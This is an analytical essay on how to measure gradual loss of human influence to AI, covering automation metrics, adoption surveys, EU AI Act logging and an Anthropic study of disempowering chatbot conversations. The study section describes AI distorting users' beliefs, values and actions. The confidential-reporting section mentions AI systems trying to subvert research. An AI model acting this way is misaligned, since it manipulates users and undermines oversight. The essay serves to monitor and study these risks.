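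Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also measure "automation debt", the share of a process's working time that falls in fully automated steps. A warning appears at 80%, unless regulation requires a person at some step. Adding up the steps is useful because people may be able to take back any one of them easily, but not the whole process. However, the exception wrongly assumes that if the law requires a person at some step, people are able to take over. Poland's job centres had a counsellor in every case, but the counsellors accepted almost every profile.

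Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a dependency ratio, which divides the AI's performance on its own by the performance of the person and the AI together. They describe a ratio between 0.8 and 1 as AI-dominated, and acknowledge that these cut-offs are rules of thumb. A bigger problem is that the ratio leaves out what the person can do alone:

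| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 90% correct | 30% correct |
| AI alone | 90% correct | 90% correct |
| Together | 95% correct | 95% correct |
| Dependency ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Performance kept without AI | 95% | 32% |

Both teams have the same dependency ratio, but if the AI stopped, the first would hardly notice and the second would be in serious trouble. The last row shows the person's performance alone divided by the team's, which is closer to what the switch-off test measures.

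Di Santi and Florida's measure of skill loss is more useful. It is the change in people's performance between periodic tests with the AI off, divided by the time between tests. They have tried it only in a computer simulation, but it needs no weights and would work in any job with a fair test. It does need more than two tests, because extrapolating from two can give implausible results. The Polish colonoscopy figures, for example, give a loss of about two percentage points a month, which would take detection to zero within a year if it continued at that rate.

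Even a good series of skill tests covers only the staff who remain. If an office cuts its caseworkers from ten to three and those three keep their skills, the tests show no loss, although the office can now take back less than a third of the work from AI.

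## Signs in the economy, culture and politics

Tests in one hospital or ministry can't show whether people are losing influence over a whole society, so Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the economy, culture and politics. Rough figures already exist for some of these metrics, but any of them could change for reasons that have little to do with a loss of human influence.

### Income, corporate decisions and spending

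One economic metric is AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. National accounts have no such category and divide the income from production mainly between workers and owners, so when software replaces a clerk, the clerk's wages become profit for the employer or the software company.

Economists can at least estimate how much AI a country produces. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on computing power for AI grew by more than 140% a year, or about 2.4-fold, in 2024 and 2025. Their brief for the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE, 2026) puts the AI sector's output at about $250 billion in 2025, a little under 1% of US GDP. Adjusted for quality, that output grew roughly 27-fold a year, much faster than spending, which implies that the price of a given amount of AI fell by about nine-tenths a year. If prices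 fall that fast, AI could take over a great deal of work while its share of GDP stays small, much as farming is essential but makes up only about 1% of US GDP.

Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) explains that the $250 billion is roughly what buyers spend on AI computing power. The figure therefore measures the production of AI, and would be the same whether buyers used the computing power to check spelling or to set wages.

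Official statistics on AI are at an early stage. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains that the product tables behind US GDP have no category for AI alone, although they distinguish three types of circular saw blade for woodworking. Statisticians would have to use outside data to separate AI-related chips, software and research from the rest, because new government surveys would take many years. Vipin Arora (2026), director of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of 2026.

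Even a good figure for AI's contribution to GDP could rise without any change in how people use AI. The United States imports much of its data-centre hardware, and Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) explains that these imports offset part of the investment in the GDP calculation. If American factories started making the same chips, the figure would go up.

Labour's share of income is a more familiar measure and relates more closely to the worry about wages. But in US businesses it fell by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before chatbots. Economists have blamed import competition, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable large firms. A new fall would be better evidence of AI's effect if it happened mainly in the industries that use AI most.

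No credible figure exists for the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Board minutes would not provide one, since directors formally approve these decisions whether people or AI did the analysis. A statistical office could adapt the survey that Chan and colleagues propose for AI companies, and ask a sample of large firms about AI's role in a fixed list of decisions, such as mergers and factory closures. But the answers would change with attitudes to AI, since managers might credit it with a successful acquisition to impress investors, or blame it for redundancies they had wanted anyway.

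The nearest figure for unsupervised AI spending comes from a survey for EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?*, in which 16% of people had used AI that acts on their behalf in the previous six months. This is a weak measure because it counts people rather than money and includes agents that ask before they buy anything. The card networks Visa and Mastercard have both developed payment credentials for AI agents, so they could provide a better measure by adding up the purchases that no person approved individually. However, that total would also rise if companies relabelled existing automatic payments, such as those for restocking a warehouse, as AI purchases.

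### Who makes what people read and watch

Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring how much of the widely consumed content people still make. Counting everything on the web would give a very different answer. Suppose AI writes 900 of 1,000 articles, with ten readers each, and people write the other 100, with 1,000 readers each. AI would have written 90% of the articles but only about 8% of what people read.

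Researchers can already sample articles and run software that looks for signs of AI writing. Dottie AI Studio's *Dead Internet Tracker* does this every month with pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Its developers warn that published estimates of AI content come from different studies and kinds of material, so their levels are noisy. Measuring how much AI writing people read would require combining such samples with audience data, which mostly belongs to platforms and publishers. The measured share of AI writing could also rise because people had picked up AI's phrasing and the software mistook their work for AI's.

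Evidence about the depth of relationships between people and AI is harder to sample because it is in private conversations. AI companies hold these conversations, and one company has analysed those it holds.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, were also on the team. The paper defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

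They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure them into putting economic needs above the environment when those are not their real priorities. Or they might be short of time and ask it to draft a public comment, which then fails to express their position.

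A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes.

The study used conversations from one week in December 2025. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each type of distortion. For distorted beliefs, leaving a minor factual error uncorrected counted as mild, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of those given by human raters. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every mild case as moderate would still meet it.

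Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Attachment to the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |

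Attachment and reliance do not count as disempowerment in the study, but conversations that showed them also had more potential for it. Among users with moderate or severe attachment, the most common pattern was to treat Claude as a substitute therapist, and romantic relationships were also common. The data on attachment are the closest thing to a measure of how deep human-AI relationships are. Measured attachment could rise because people were lonelier for other reasons, or because they had become more willing to confide in a machine.

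The severe rates are so low that even rare classifier mistakes would matter a lot. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, about 65% of the severe cases it found would be mistakes.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some type of harm, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. Fewer conversations showed signs that harm had happened. Users had apparently acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions they regretted, such as sending a message Claude had drafted, in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret sending a message don't tell the chatbot.

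Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase.

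A change in who gives ratings could explain the rise in the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 300 are complaints about basic failures and 20 have disempowerment potential. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, that share rises from 2% to 2.5%. The researchers name this as one of several possibilities and do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

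The ratings are a reason not to use satisfaction as an indicator. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. They were below average only where there were signs, often including regret, that users' actions or value judgements had been distorted.

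None of these rates can represent a whole population. About 40% of Claude conversations involve software development, and another company's users may want something quite different. For example, two chatbots could behave identically, with potential for disempowerment in 8% of relationship conversations and 0.5% of all others. If relationships made up 5% of conversations on the first and 30% on the second, their overall rates would be about 0.9% and 2.8%. Real chatbots also behave differently from one another, and many people don't use chatbots at all.

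Rates per conversation don't convert easily into rates per person. If severe potential for distorted beliefs occurred at random across conversations, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a one in three chance of at least one such case. If it occurred only among 1% of users, the other 99% would have no chance of one. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell which pattern was closer to the truth. They have published their classification prompts, so other companies could repeat the analysis, ideally with human raters checking a sample from each company. The results would still describe individuals' judgement, not their influence over society.

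### Legislation and the effect of votes

The complexity of legislation is meant to show whether people can still understand the laws that govern them. It is one of the easiest metrics to calculate because laws are public and go back decades. Researchers can count their length, cross-references and average sentence length, and compare the results with those from before AI. But legislation can also become more complex because the subjects it covers do, as with finance and medicine, or because lobbyists win exemptions. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, already ran to more than 800 pages. AI could even make the text simpler while legislators understood less of what it would do. A more direct test would give legislators sample cases and ask how a bill they had voted on applied to each.

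Political scientists measure the effect of democratic mechanisms by comparing what the public wants with what governments later do. The best-known American study, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, covered 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence once the researchers accounted for the preferences of economic elites and organised interests. Other political scientists dispute how to interpret this result, partly because the rich and the middle class agree on most questions. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, cites the study as evidence that democracies were unequal before AI, and argues that AI could make this worse. Low responsiveness today is weak evidence about AI's effect, because the study found low responsiveness in data that ended two decades before ChatGPT.

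High responsiveness can be misleading too. If the same AI systems shaped public opinion and advised ministers, policy could match the polls perfectly.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a smaller process that would be easier to study. Many government agencies invite public comments before they make a rule, and officials have tended to treat a long, well-argued comment as a sign that its author cares and knows the subject. Once AI can write such comments for everyone, officials can no longer infer this, even if every comment comes from a real person with a verified identity. Agencies could track the share of comments that lead to changes in the final rule. If that share fell as the number of comments grew, officials might be overwhelmed, or the extra comments might just repeat one another.

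### Public dashboards

Several websites already try to track AI's influence. One of the most detailed is thinkwright's *AI Delegation Curve*, which combines nine areas, including content moderation, lending, medicine and education, into a score from 0 to 100. The score for the second quarter of 2026 was 45.8, up 8.1 points since 2025, which moved it from the "nominal" band to the "elevated" band. The developers publish their data, formulas and weights, so anyone can check the calculation.

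The score is hard to interpret because it combines rates of automated enforcement with surveys of AI adoption. It could rise because platforms removed more posts without a moderator or because more lawyers tried a chatbot. The developers caution that the score is not a literal share of human decisions, but in their short description of the project they call it an index of "what percentage of consequential decisions are delegated to AI", and many readers will take it that way.

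The websites *AI Dominance Monitor* and *Tracking AI Control Progression* are not usable as evidence of a trend. The first publishes daily scores for labour, the military, government and media, which the AI model Claude Sonnet produces after running five web searches. The model is instructed to count only confirmed events and data, not commentary, but a score could still move because journalists covered AI more one week or because the developers switched to a newer model. The second site puts 12 systems on a six-stage path towards AI control and marks four of them as less than 30 days from the next stage, but gives no sources or method.

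*The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), introduces a narrower tool. The dashboard multiplies the job cuts that employers attribute to AI by average salaries to estimate the wage loss per person in each state. The estimates depend on employers' explanations, which may be self-serving, and omit jobs that companies never advertise because AI does the work.

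Dottie AI Studio takes the most careful approach. It compares separate signals to see whether they point the same way, rather than combining them into a single score. The signals include traffic from AI bots, the number of active Wikipedia editors and the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because several could move at once if people asked chatbots instead of using websites. Those people may also be getting better answers than before.

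### Links between the economy, culture and politics

Kulveit and colleagues want to track how influence in one area spreads to another, as well as each area on its own, because figures for one area can miss this spread. Suppose labour's share of income falls by ten percentage points in two countries. In the first, voters elect a government that taxes AI profits and pays for retraining. In the second, AI companies spend part of their profits on defeating such a tax. The economic figures are the same, but only in the second country has the loss of income also weakened people's ability to respond.

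Some of this spread does not require advanced AI. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* observes that people with an economic interest in AI are already turning it into political influence. Its authors had once imagined that AI systems would do the lobbying. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture instead. It argues that culture shapes the values people govern by, so a distorted culture leads to bad politics, then to bad economic regulation, and then to faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. As evidence, it cites the effect of social media algorithms on political debate and elections, but the evidence for that effect is mixed. In experiments during the 2020 US election, switching Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months had no significant effect on their political polarisation.

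A few links have obvious indicators. Governments know what share of their revenue comes from taxes on wages, which affects how much they depend on working people. Many countries require companies to declare what they spend on lobbying. But the wage-tax share falls when a population ages or a government raises sales taxes, and lobbying doesn't always get the result its funders want.

Proving that one change caused another is even harder. If AI use, lobbying and the length of laws all rise steadily for ten years, the three series will correlate almost perfectly, whether or not any of them affects the others. Better AI could be driving all three, or they could be rising for unrelated reasons. Delays add to the difficulty, because a fall in wages might change votes at the next election, policy two years after that and regulation later still, by which time AI would have changed as well.

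Researchers could learn more by comparing towns whose main employer automated early with similar towns where it automated later. They could check whether local politicians became less responsive to residents sooner in the towns that automated early. This requires data for small areas. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index of generative AI use by sector and region, which would combine surveys with usage data from AI providers. The index would provide the economic data, but researchers would still need political data for the same towns and years.

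## Who would collect the figures and how they become comparable

No single organisation holds all the data for these indicators. When a benefits office uses AI to assess claims, the office knows which claims it granted and how often its officials changed the software's recommendation. The AI company knows which model processed the files and when it last updated that model, but not whether officials followed the recommendations. Claimants may not know that AI was involved. Anyone compiling a statistic has to find out who keeps the records, whether the law can compel those record keepers to share the figures, and what results they would prefer.

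### Who holds the data

| Indicator | Best source | Existing legal power | Reason to withhold or flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision automation share | The office or firm that makes the decisions | The Digital Services Act for large platforms, supervision for banks, audit for government, little for other firms | Reporting a human decision-maker avoids legal limits on automated decisions |
| Override rate | The same organisation's case records | The same, plus access to some logs under the EU's AI Act from December 2027 | A low rate suggests careless review, and a high one suggests bad software |
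| Share of AI errors that reviewers catch | Auditors who plant errors | Audit offices and supervisors in their own sectors; elsewhere the organisation has to agree | A poor result could lead to lawsuits over past decisions |
| Dependence on AI | Firms for their fallback plans, suppliers for shared infrastructure | DORA for EU financial firms, few equivalents elsewhere | Firms want to look well prepared, and suppliers may not want to name their subcontractors |

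Regulators have the strongest powers to collect figures, but usually over only one sector. Some of the gaps in coverage are deliberate. A government that could inspect newspapers' editorial records to measure AI's influence would itself threaten the independence of the press, so audience surveys and samples of published articles are safer sources.

AI companies have the most detailed logs of what people ask AI to do. But a company can't tell from its logs whether an official signed a letter that its model drafted. It also has an incentive to emphasize how much its agents do alone when talking to customers, and how closely people supervise them when talking to regulators. Comparing what it tells each audience would be an easy first check.

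Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test AI models, mostly with the companies' voluntary cooperation. They can measure how strongly a model influences people in an experiment, but they don't see how many offices use it or for what. They could help by writing a standard set of seeded-error tests for auditors in different countries to use.

Researchers can sometimes estimate a figure without asking the organisation that holds the data for it. EU data protection law lets people ask whether software alone made a significant decision about them. If 1,000 randomly chosen loan applicants all asked, researchers could estimate the lenders' decision automation share to within about three percentage points. The answers would still come from the lenders, but a false answer to an applicant would expose them to more legal risk than a flattering answer to a survey.

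Surveys of managers need a similar check. A Eurobarometer poll asked small and medium-sized European companies about AI and "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps to organise staff. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 90% of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. The first figure counts companies and the second apparently counts decisions, which few managers can have tallied. Workers might give a different account. A survey published by the European Commission (2025) found that about one in three EU workers use AI tools at work, and noted that monitoring and management technologies can reduce workers' autonomy, particularly in transport and mining. Asking managers and staff at the same firms the same questions would show how much their answers differ.

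### What the EU's AI Act will record

The AI Act looks like a natural source of figures because it requires human oversight, logs and incident reports for high-risk systems. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The systems must record events automatically, and developers and these organisations must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Developers must report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days.

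Most of this does not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties on oversight and logs to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duty to report incidents is in a different chapter of the Act, but it is unlikely to produce many reports on high-risk systems before those dates, because the rules on which systems count as high-risk were also postponed. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

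Even when all the duties apply, none of them will produce a statistic on human influence. The logs stay with the companies, and an authority must give reasons when it requests access. A firm that deletes its logs after six months cannot supply a yearly comparison unless somebody extracts the figures first. The official's final decision may also be stored in a separate case system, so that the log records what the AI recommended but not whether anyone overruled it.

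Incident reports are even less suitable. They cover events such as deaths, serious damage and breaches of fundamental rights. If software took over every decision in a benefits office and made no serious mistakes, the office would have no incidents to report.

A short annual return would fix much of this. Each organisation would report how many decisions of a given type it made, how many took effect without a person deciding, and how many AI recommendations a person changed. The postponement makes this easier to arrange. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for it was to ensure companies have the technical standards they need before the duties begin. The drafters of any unfinished standards could require logs to store these three numbers, which would cost far less than changing the software later.

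### From a national question to a harmonised statistic

The question of whether a business uses AI is closer to becoming an international statistic than any other question about AI. Questions about automated decisions or fallback plans would have to go through the same steps to become international statistics.

Statisticians first decide what counts as "using AI", which could mean that one employee sometimes asks a chatbot for help or that the firm could not operate without AI. They then need a definition of AI. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, defines an AI system roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Lawyers can use this definition, but a restaurant owner would struggle to tell whether it covers a booking system, so questionnaires give examples.

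The survey question puts the definition into a form a busy manager can answer. The US Census Bureau asks one yes-or-no question about the previous two weeks, with examples in brackets. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, lists technologies such as text analysis and speech recognition, and counts a firm that uses at least one of them. The length of the list affects the result. Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) reports that 13.8% of firms in Latvia use AI to analyse text, 11.8% use it to generate images, video or sound, and 18.5% use at least one AI technology. A questionnaire that listed only text analysis would therefore have missed about a quarter of the users.

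Next, interviewers try the question on a small number of people and ask how they arrived at their answers. This is called cognitive testing, and it could reveal, for instance, that bookkeepers say no because they don't think of their accounting software as AI. According to the filing for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, the Office of Management and Budget, which approves US federal surveys, cleared an extra set of AI questions in May 2025 on condition that the Bureau submit the final version after such tests.

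A pilot then tests the question on a larger scale. If the question replaces an older one, the best design gives each version to a random half of the sample. Suppose 10,000 firms answer each version, and 10% say yes to the old one and 18% to the new one. The margin of error for the difference is about one percentage point, so statisticians would know that the new wording adds seven to nine points and could link the two series.

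For other countries to copy the question, somebody has to write a model survey that sets out the wording, the definitions and which firms to include. The OECD has one for businesses' use of digital technology. An international body then adopts the standard, and its authority determines whether countries must follow it. EU law obliges member states to collect Eurostat's figures, but countries can choose which parts, if any, of the OECD's model to use. National offices translate the questions, draw a sample from their business registers and collect the answers.

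The last step is to check quality, including response rates, sampling error and breaks in the series. Statistics Finland adopted a new classification of industries when it published *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), so a change in one industry's rate of AI use could mean that some firms moved to another category.

Harmonised figures can also leave out the sectors that matter most for human influence. According to the method notes in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, Eurostat's 2024 survey covered firms with at least ten workers in sections C to J and L to N of the EU's industrial classification, plus computer repair. The best-harmonised figures on AI use therefore omitted banks, which are in section K, and ministries, schools and hospitals, which are in sections after N.

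### How wording changes the rate

The US series shows how much the wording matters. The Census Bureau sends its survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business gets it every twelve weeks. The survey originally asked whether the business had used AI in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover any business function, which raised the measured rate to about 18% within a few weeks, a larger increase than in the previous two years.

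The change improved the question, which had left out firms that used AI only for their accounts or emails. But joining the two series would show a sudden jump in adoption that never happened. The wording has since stayed the same long enough to show real growth, from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

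About 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Eurostat figures reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Some national statistics offices have since published results for 2026. In Germany the share rose by 11 percentage points in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and in Finland it rose by 17. The OECD mostly compiles official surveys like these, so its figure of about 20% of firms in 2025 combines answers to several national questions.

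| Survey | Firms covered | What counts as use | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, first wording | All sizes | AI in producing goods or services | About 10%, late 2025 |
| US, broader wording | All sizes | AI in any business function | 24.6%, autumn 2026 |
| EU | Ten or more employees | At least one listed technology | 20%, 2025 |
| Germany | As for the EU | As for the EU | 37%, 2026 |
| Finland | As for the EU | As for the EU | 55%, 2026 |
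| Latvia | As for the EU | As for the EU | 18.5%, 2026 |
| Eurobarometer | Small and medium-sized | AI or algorithmic management | 42%, 2026 |

The comparison within the EU is fairly sound, but the one across the Atlantic isn't, so the figures don't establish that German firms are well ahead of American ones. The US figure includes tiny firms, but this probably makes little difference. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026 and found rates of 23.3% for firms with one to four employees, 22.1% for those with 10 to 19, and 40.7% for those with at least 250. Most firms are small, so leaving out the smallest would hardly change the overall US rate.

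The format of the question may matter more. Latvia's overall rate is lower than the US rate, yet 62.9% of large Latvian firms report using AI, compared with 40.7% of large American ones. Large Latvian firms may really be ahead, but the list of technologies in Latvia's survey could also remind managers of uses that the single yes-or-no question in the US survey would not. Only a survey that used both formats in the same country could settle this.

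Surveys also differ in what they count. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) discusses a Federal Reserve note that put three US adoption figures from the end of 2025 side by side: about 18% of firms in the Census survey, 41% of workers in a survey of individuals, and 78% in the Atlanta Fed's business survey. Brown explains that the Census counts every firm equally, while the Atlanta Fed weights firms by their number of employees. Suppose nine firms have ten employees each and don't use AI, while a tenth firm has 910 employees, 50 of whom use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, or 91% if firms are weighted by number of employees, and 5% of workers use it.

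However, weighting can't explain the whole gap. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the rate from 18% to only 32%, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. Differences in who answers the surveys may explain some of the rest. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so a high adoption rate doesn't necessarily mean heavy use.

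Political decisions can also make a survey's figures hard to compare over time. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Twenty days later the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", noting that this was formerly called AI. The examples in the question also differ from those in the November 2025 version. The share of firms answering "do not know" then rose, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). The confusion is understandable, because "super intelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) adds that some agencies still write "AI". An international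 standard would give statisticians a fixed wording to keep using with part of the sample, even if a government renamed the subject of its survey.

All these surveys ask whether firms use AI, but that doesn't show who makes the decisions. Some ask for a little more detail. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the UK government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, also covers how often firms use AI, what share of their staff use it and how important it is to them. To measure who decides, a survey could ask how many job applications a firm received last month and how many its software rejected before anyone read them. To measure dependence, it could ask when the firm last ran a named function without AI. Managers can look up these facts, so the answers should be less sensitive to wording than answers about "use", although firms that don't keep such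 records would have to start.

### Confidential reporting

Some of the most useful figures are trade secrets. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals, and consider four metrics promising for it: AI use in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, how companies divide computing power between activities, and the share of research spending that goes on computing rather than people. Auditors could check the spending share against invoices and payroll. Outside researchers can also estimate how companies use computing power from public sources, which would help expose implausible reports.

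A published total can reveal a company's figure when only a few companies contribute to it. Suppose three companies report 300, 60 and 40 high-stakes decisions that rested mainly on an AI recommendation, and the government publishes the total of 400. The second company can subtract its own 60 to learn that the other two made 340 between them. If it guesses that the largest made all 340, its estimate is only 13% too high. Statistical offices commonly withhold a total that lets one contributor estimate another's figure this closely. Because there are only a handful of leading AI companies, these offices might have to withhold most of the totals.

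An alternative is to publish how many companies have passed a threshold, for instance that two out of six allow AI to start a large training run without human approval. Readers would not know which two, although rivals might guess.

Who receives the reports also affects how honestly firms answer and whether anyone can act on what they say. Statistical offices have long experience of protecting firms' answers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analyses the US survey, could be released only after the Census Bureau had reviewed it for anything that might expose confidential data. The UN's principles for official statistics allow individual records to be used only for statistical purposes. Firms can therefore answer honestly without fear of punishment, but a statistician who learned that a company had handed a dangerous decision to AI could not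 tell the regulator. A regulator could act on the same report, so firms would be less likely to submit it. Governments could have statistical offices collect the long-run series and regulators require immediate reports of a few named events.

### Countries that cannot collect the figures

Many countries lack an up-to-date register of businesses from which to draw a sample, let alone staff to test new questions. Eurostat's 2026 report on AI covers countries hoping to join the EU only where results were available, according to Western Balkans Info Hub's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union*. Poorer countries elsewhere often have less data. Even the OECD sometimes uses a sample chosen for convenience. Portugal Global's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) describes the OECD's latest survey of small firms, which had over 2,000 respondents in 12 countries,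 as non-representative. The survey's results can suggest what holds small firms back, but not how many use AI.

Missing countries make a global figure very uncertain. If 50 countries report an average rate of 40% and 100 report nothing, the average across all 150 could be 17% or 53%, depending on whether the missing countries average 5% or 60%.

Countries where few people use AI may still have handed many decisions to it. In 2020, for example, Togo used machine learning on satellite images and mobile phone records to help choose who would receive emergency cash. A government with few officials may have more reason than a rich one to let software decide. Such systems often involve foreign suppliers or donors, whose contracts could require them to count the decisions. That would cost the country little and cover the decisions with the highest stakes, even if the country could not run a national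 business survey. For broader coverage, countries could add two or three questions to their existing household or labour surveys.

### Possible hosts

The OECD is the quickest place to start because it already has a model survey, a widely used definition of AI and a database of national results. It also runs a voluntary scheme in which AI companies describe how they manage risks, but most of the answers are in prose, so nobody can add them up. The OECD's greatest weakness is that neither China nor India is a member.

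The UN Statistical Commission, which brings together chief statisticians from around the world, has authority that the OECD lacks. It adopts standards such as the rules for calculating GDP, and countries outside the rich world have a say in setting them. But it works by broad agreement, so a government that doesn't want to reveal how much its ministries rely on AI could press for a vaguer definition.

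The International Labour Organization is better suited to questions about work. Its conference of labour statisticians wrote the definition of unemployment that most countries use, and the organisation gives employers and trade unions a formal role alongside governments. It could develop questions on whether workers can overrule AI and whether they still practise their skills, but it would have little standing to ask how a parliament drafts laws or how a court uses software.

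The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, but has no permanent staff to run a survey. It can ask other bodies to run one, much as it backed a programme by the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board to fill gaps in financial data after the 2008 financial crisis. The UK holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and in November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced plans to use it to seek an agreement that would include disclosure of AI risks and incidents, and independent checks. Incident disclosures would miss gradual loss of control for the same reason the AI Act's reports will, so the agreement would also need to cover routine figures. Independent checks could help more if inspectors could examine the organisations that use AI as well as the companies that build it.

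## International scientific assessments of AI and the climate panel they are modelled on

Once comparable statistics on AI exist, international assessments can interpret them for governments. The two that cover AI are the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the reports of the UN Scientific Panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Both resemble the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate research for governments since 1988.

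### How the climate panel writes a report

An IPCC report begins with scoping. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, who meet to draft a chapter outline. Governments then approve the outline, so they influence which questions the report addresses before authors start writing.

The climate panel's member governments and observer organisations nominate authors for its reports. A bureau of scientists chooses among the nominees by expertise and tries to balance regions and genders. The authors work unpaid. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 publications.

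Outside experts review the first draft. The authors revise it and send a second draft, with a draft summary for policymakers, to experts and governments. Governments comment again on the final draft of the summary. Authors must consider every comment, and review editors check that they do. The 2021 report drew about 78,000 comments, which the IPCC published with the authors' responses, so anyone can see which objections the authors rejected and why.

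Authors use fixed terms to express how sure they are. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between studies as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. When they can estimate a probability, they use "likely" for at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%.

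Fixed terms for likelihood let readers compare one report with the next. In 2001, the IPCC considered it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 very likely. By 2021, it called human influence on the warming unequivocal. A similar series on AI could show governments that evidence was strengthening well before anyone was certain.

The scale would also separate conclusions that are easy to confuse. Suppose ten countries had counted automated benefits decisions in the same way for five years, and nine reported a rise. A panel could have high confidence that software was deciding more benefits claims. If only two of the countries had tested whether officials still caught the software's mistakes, the panel could have only low confidence that officials were losing influence.

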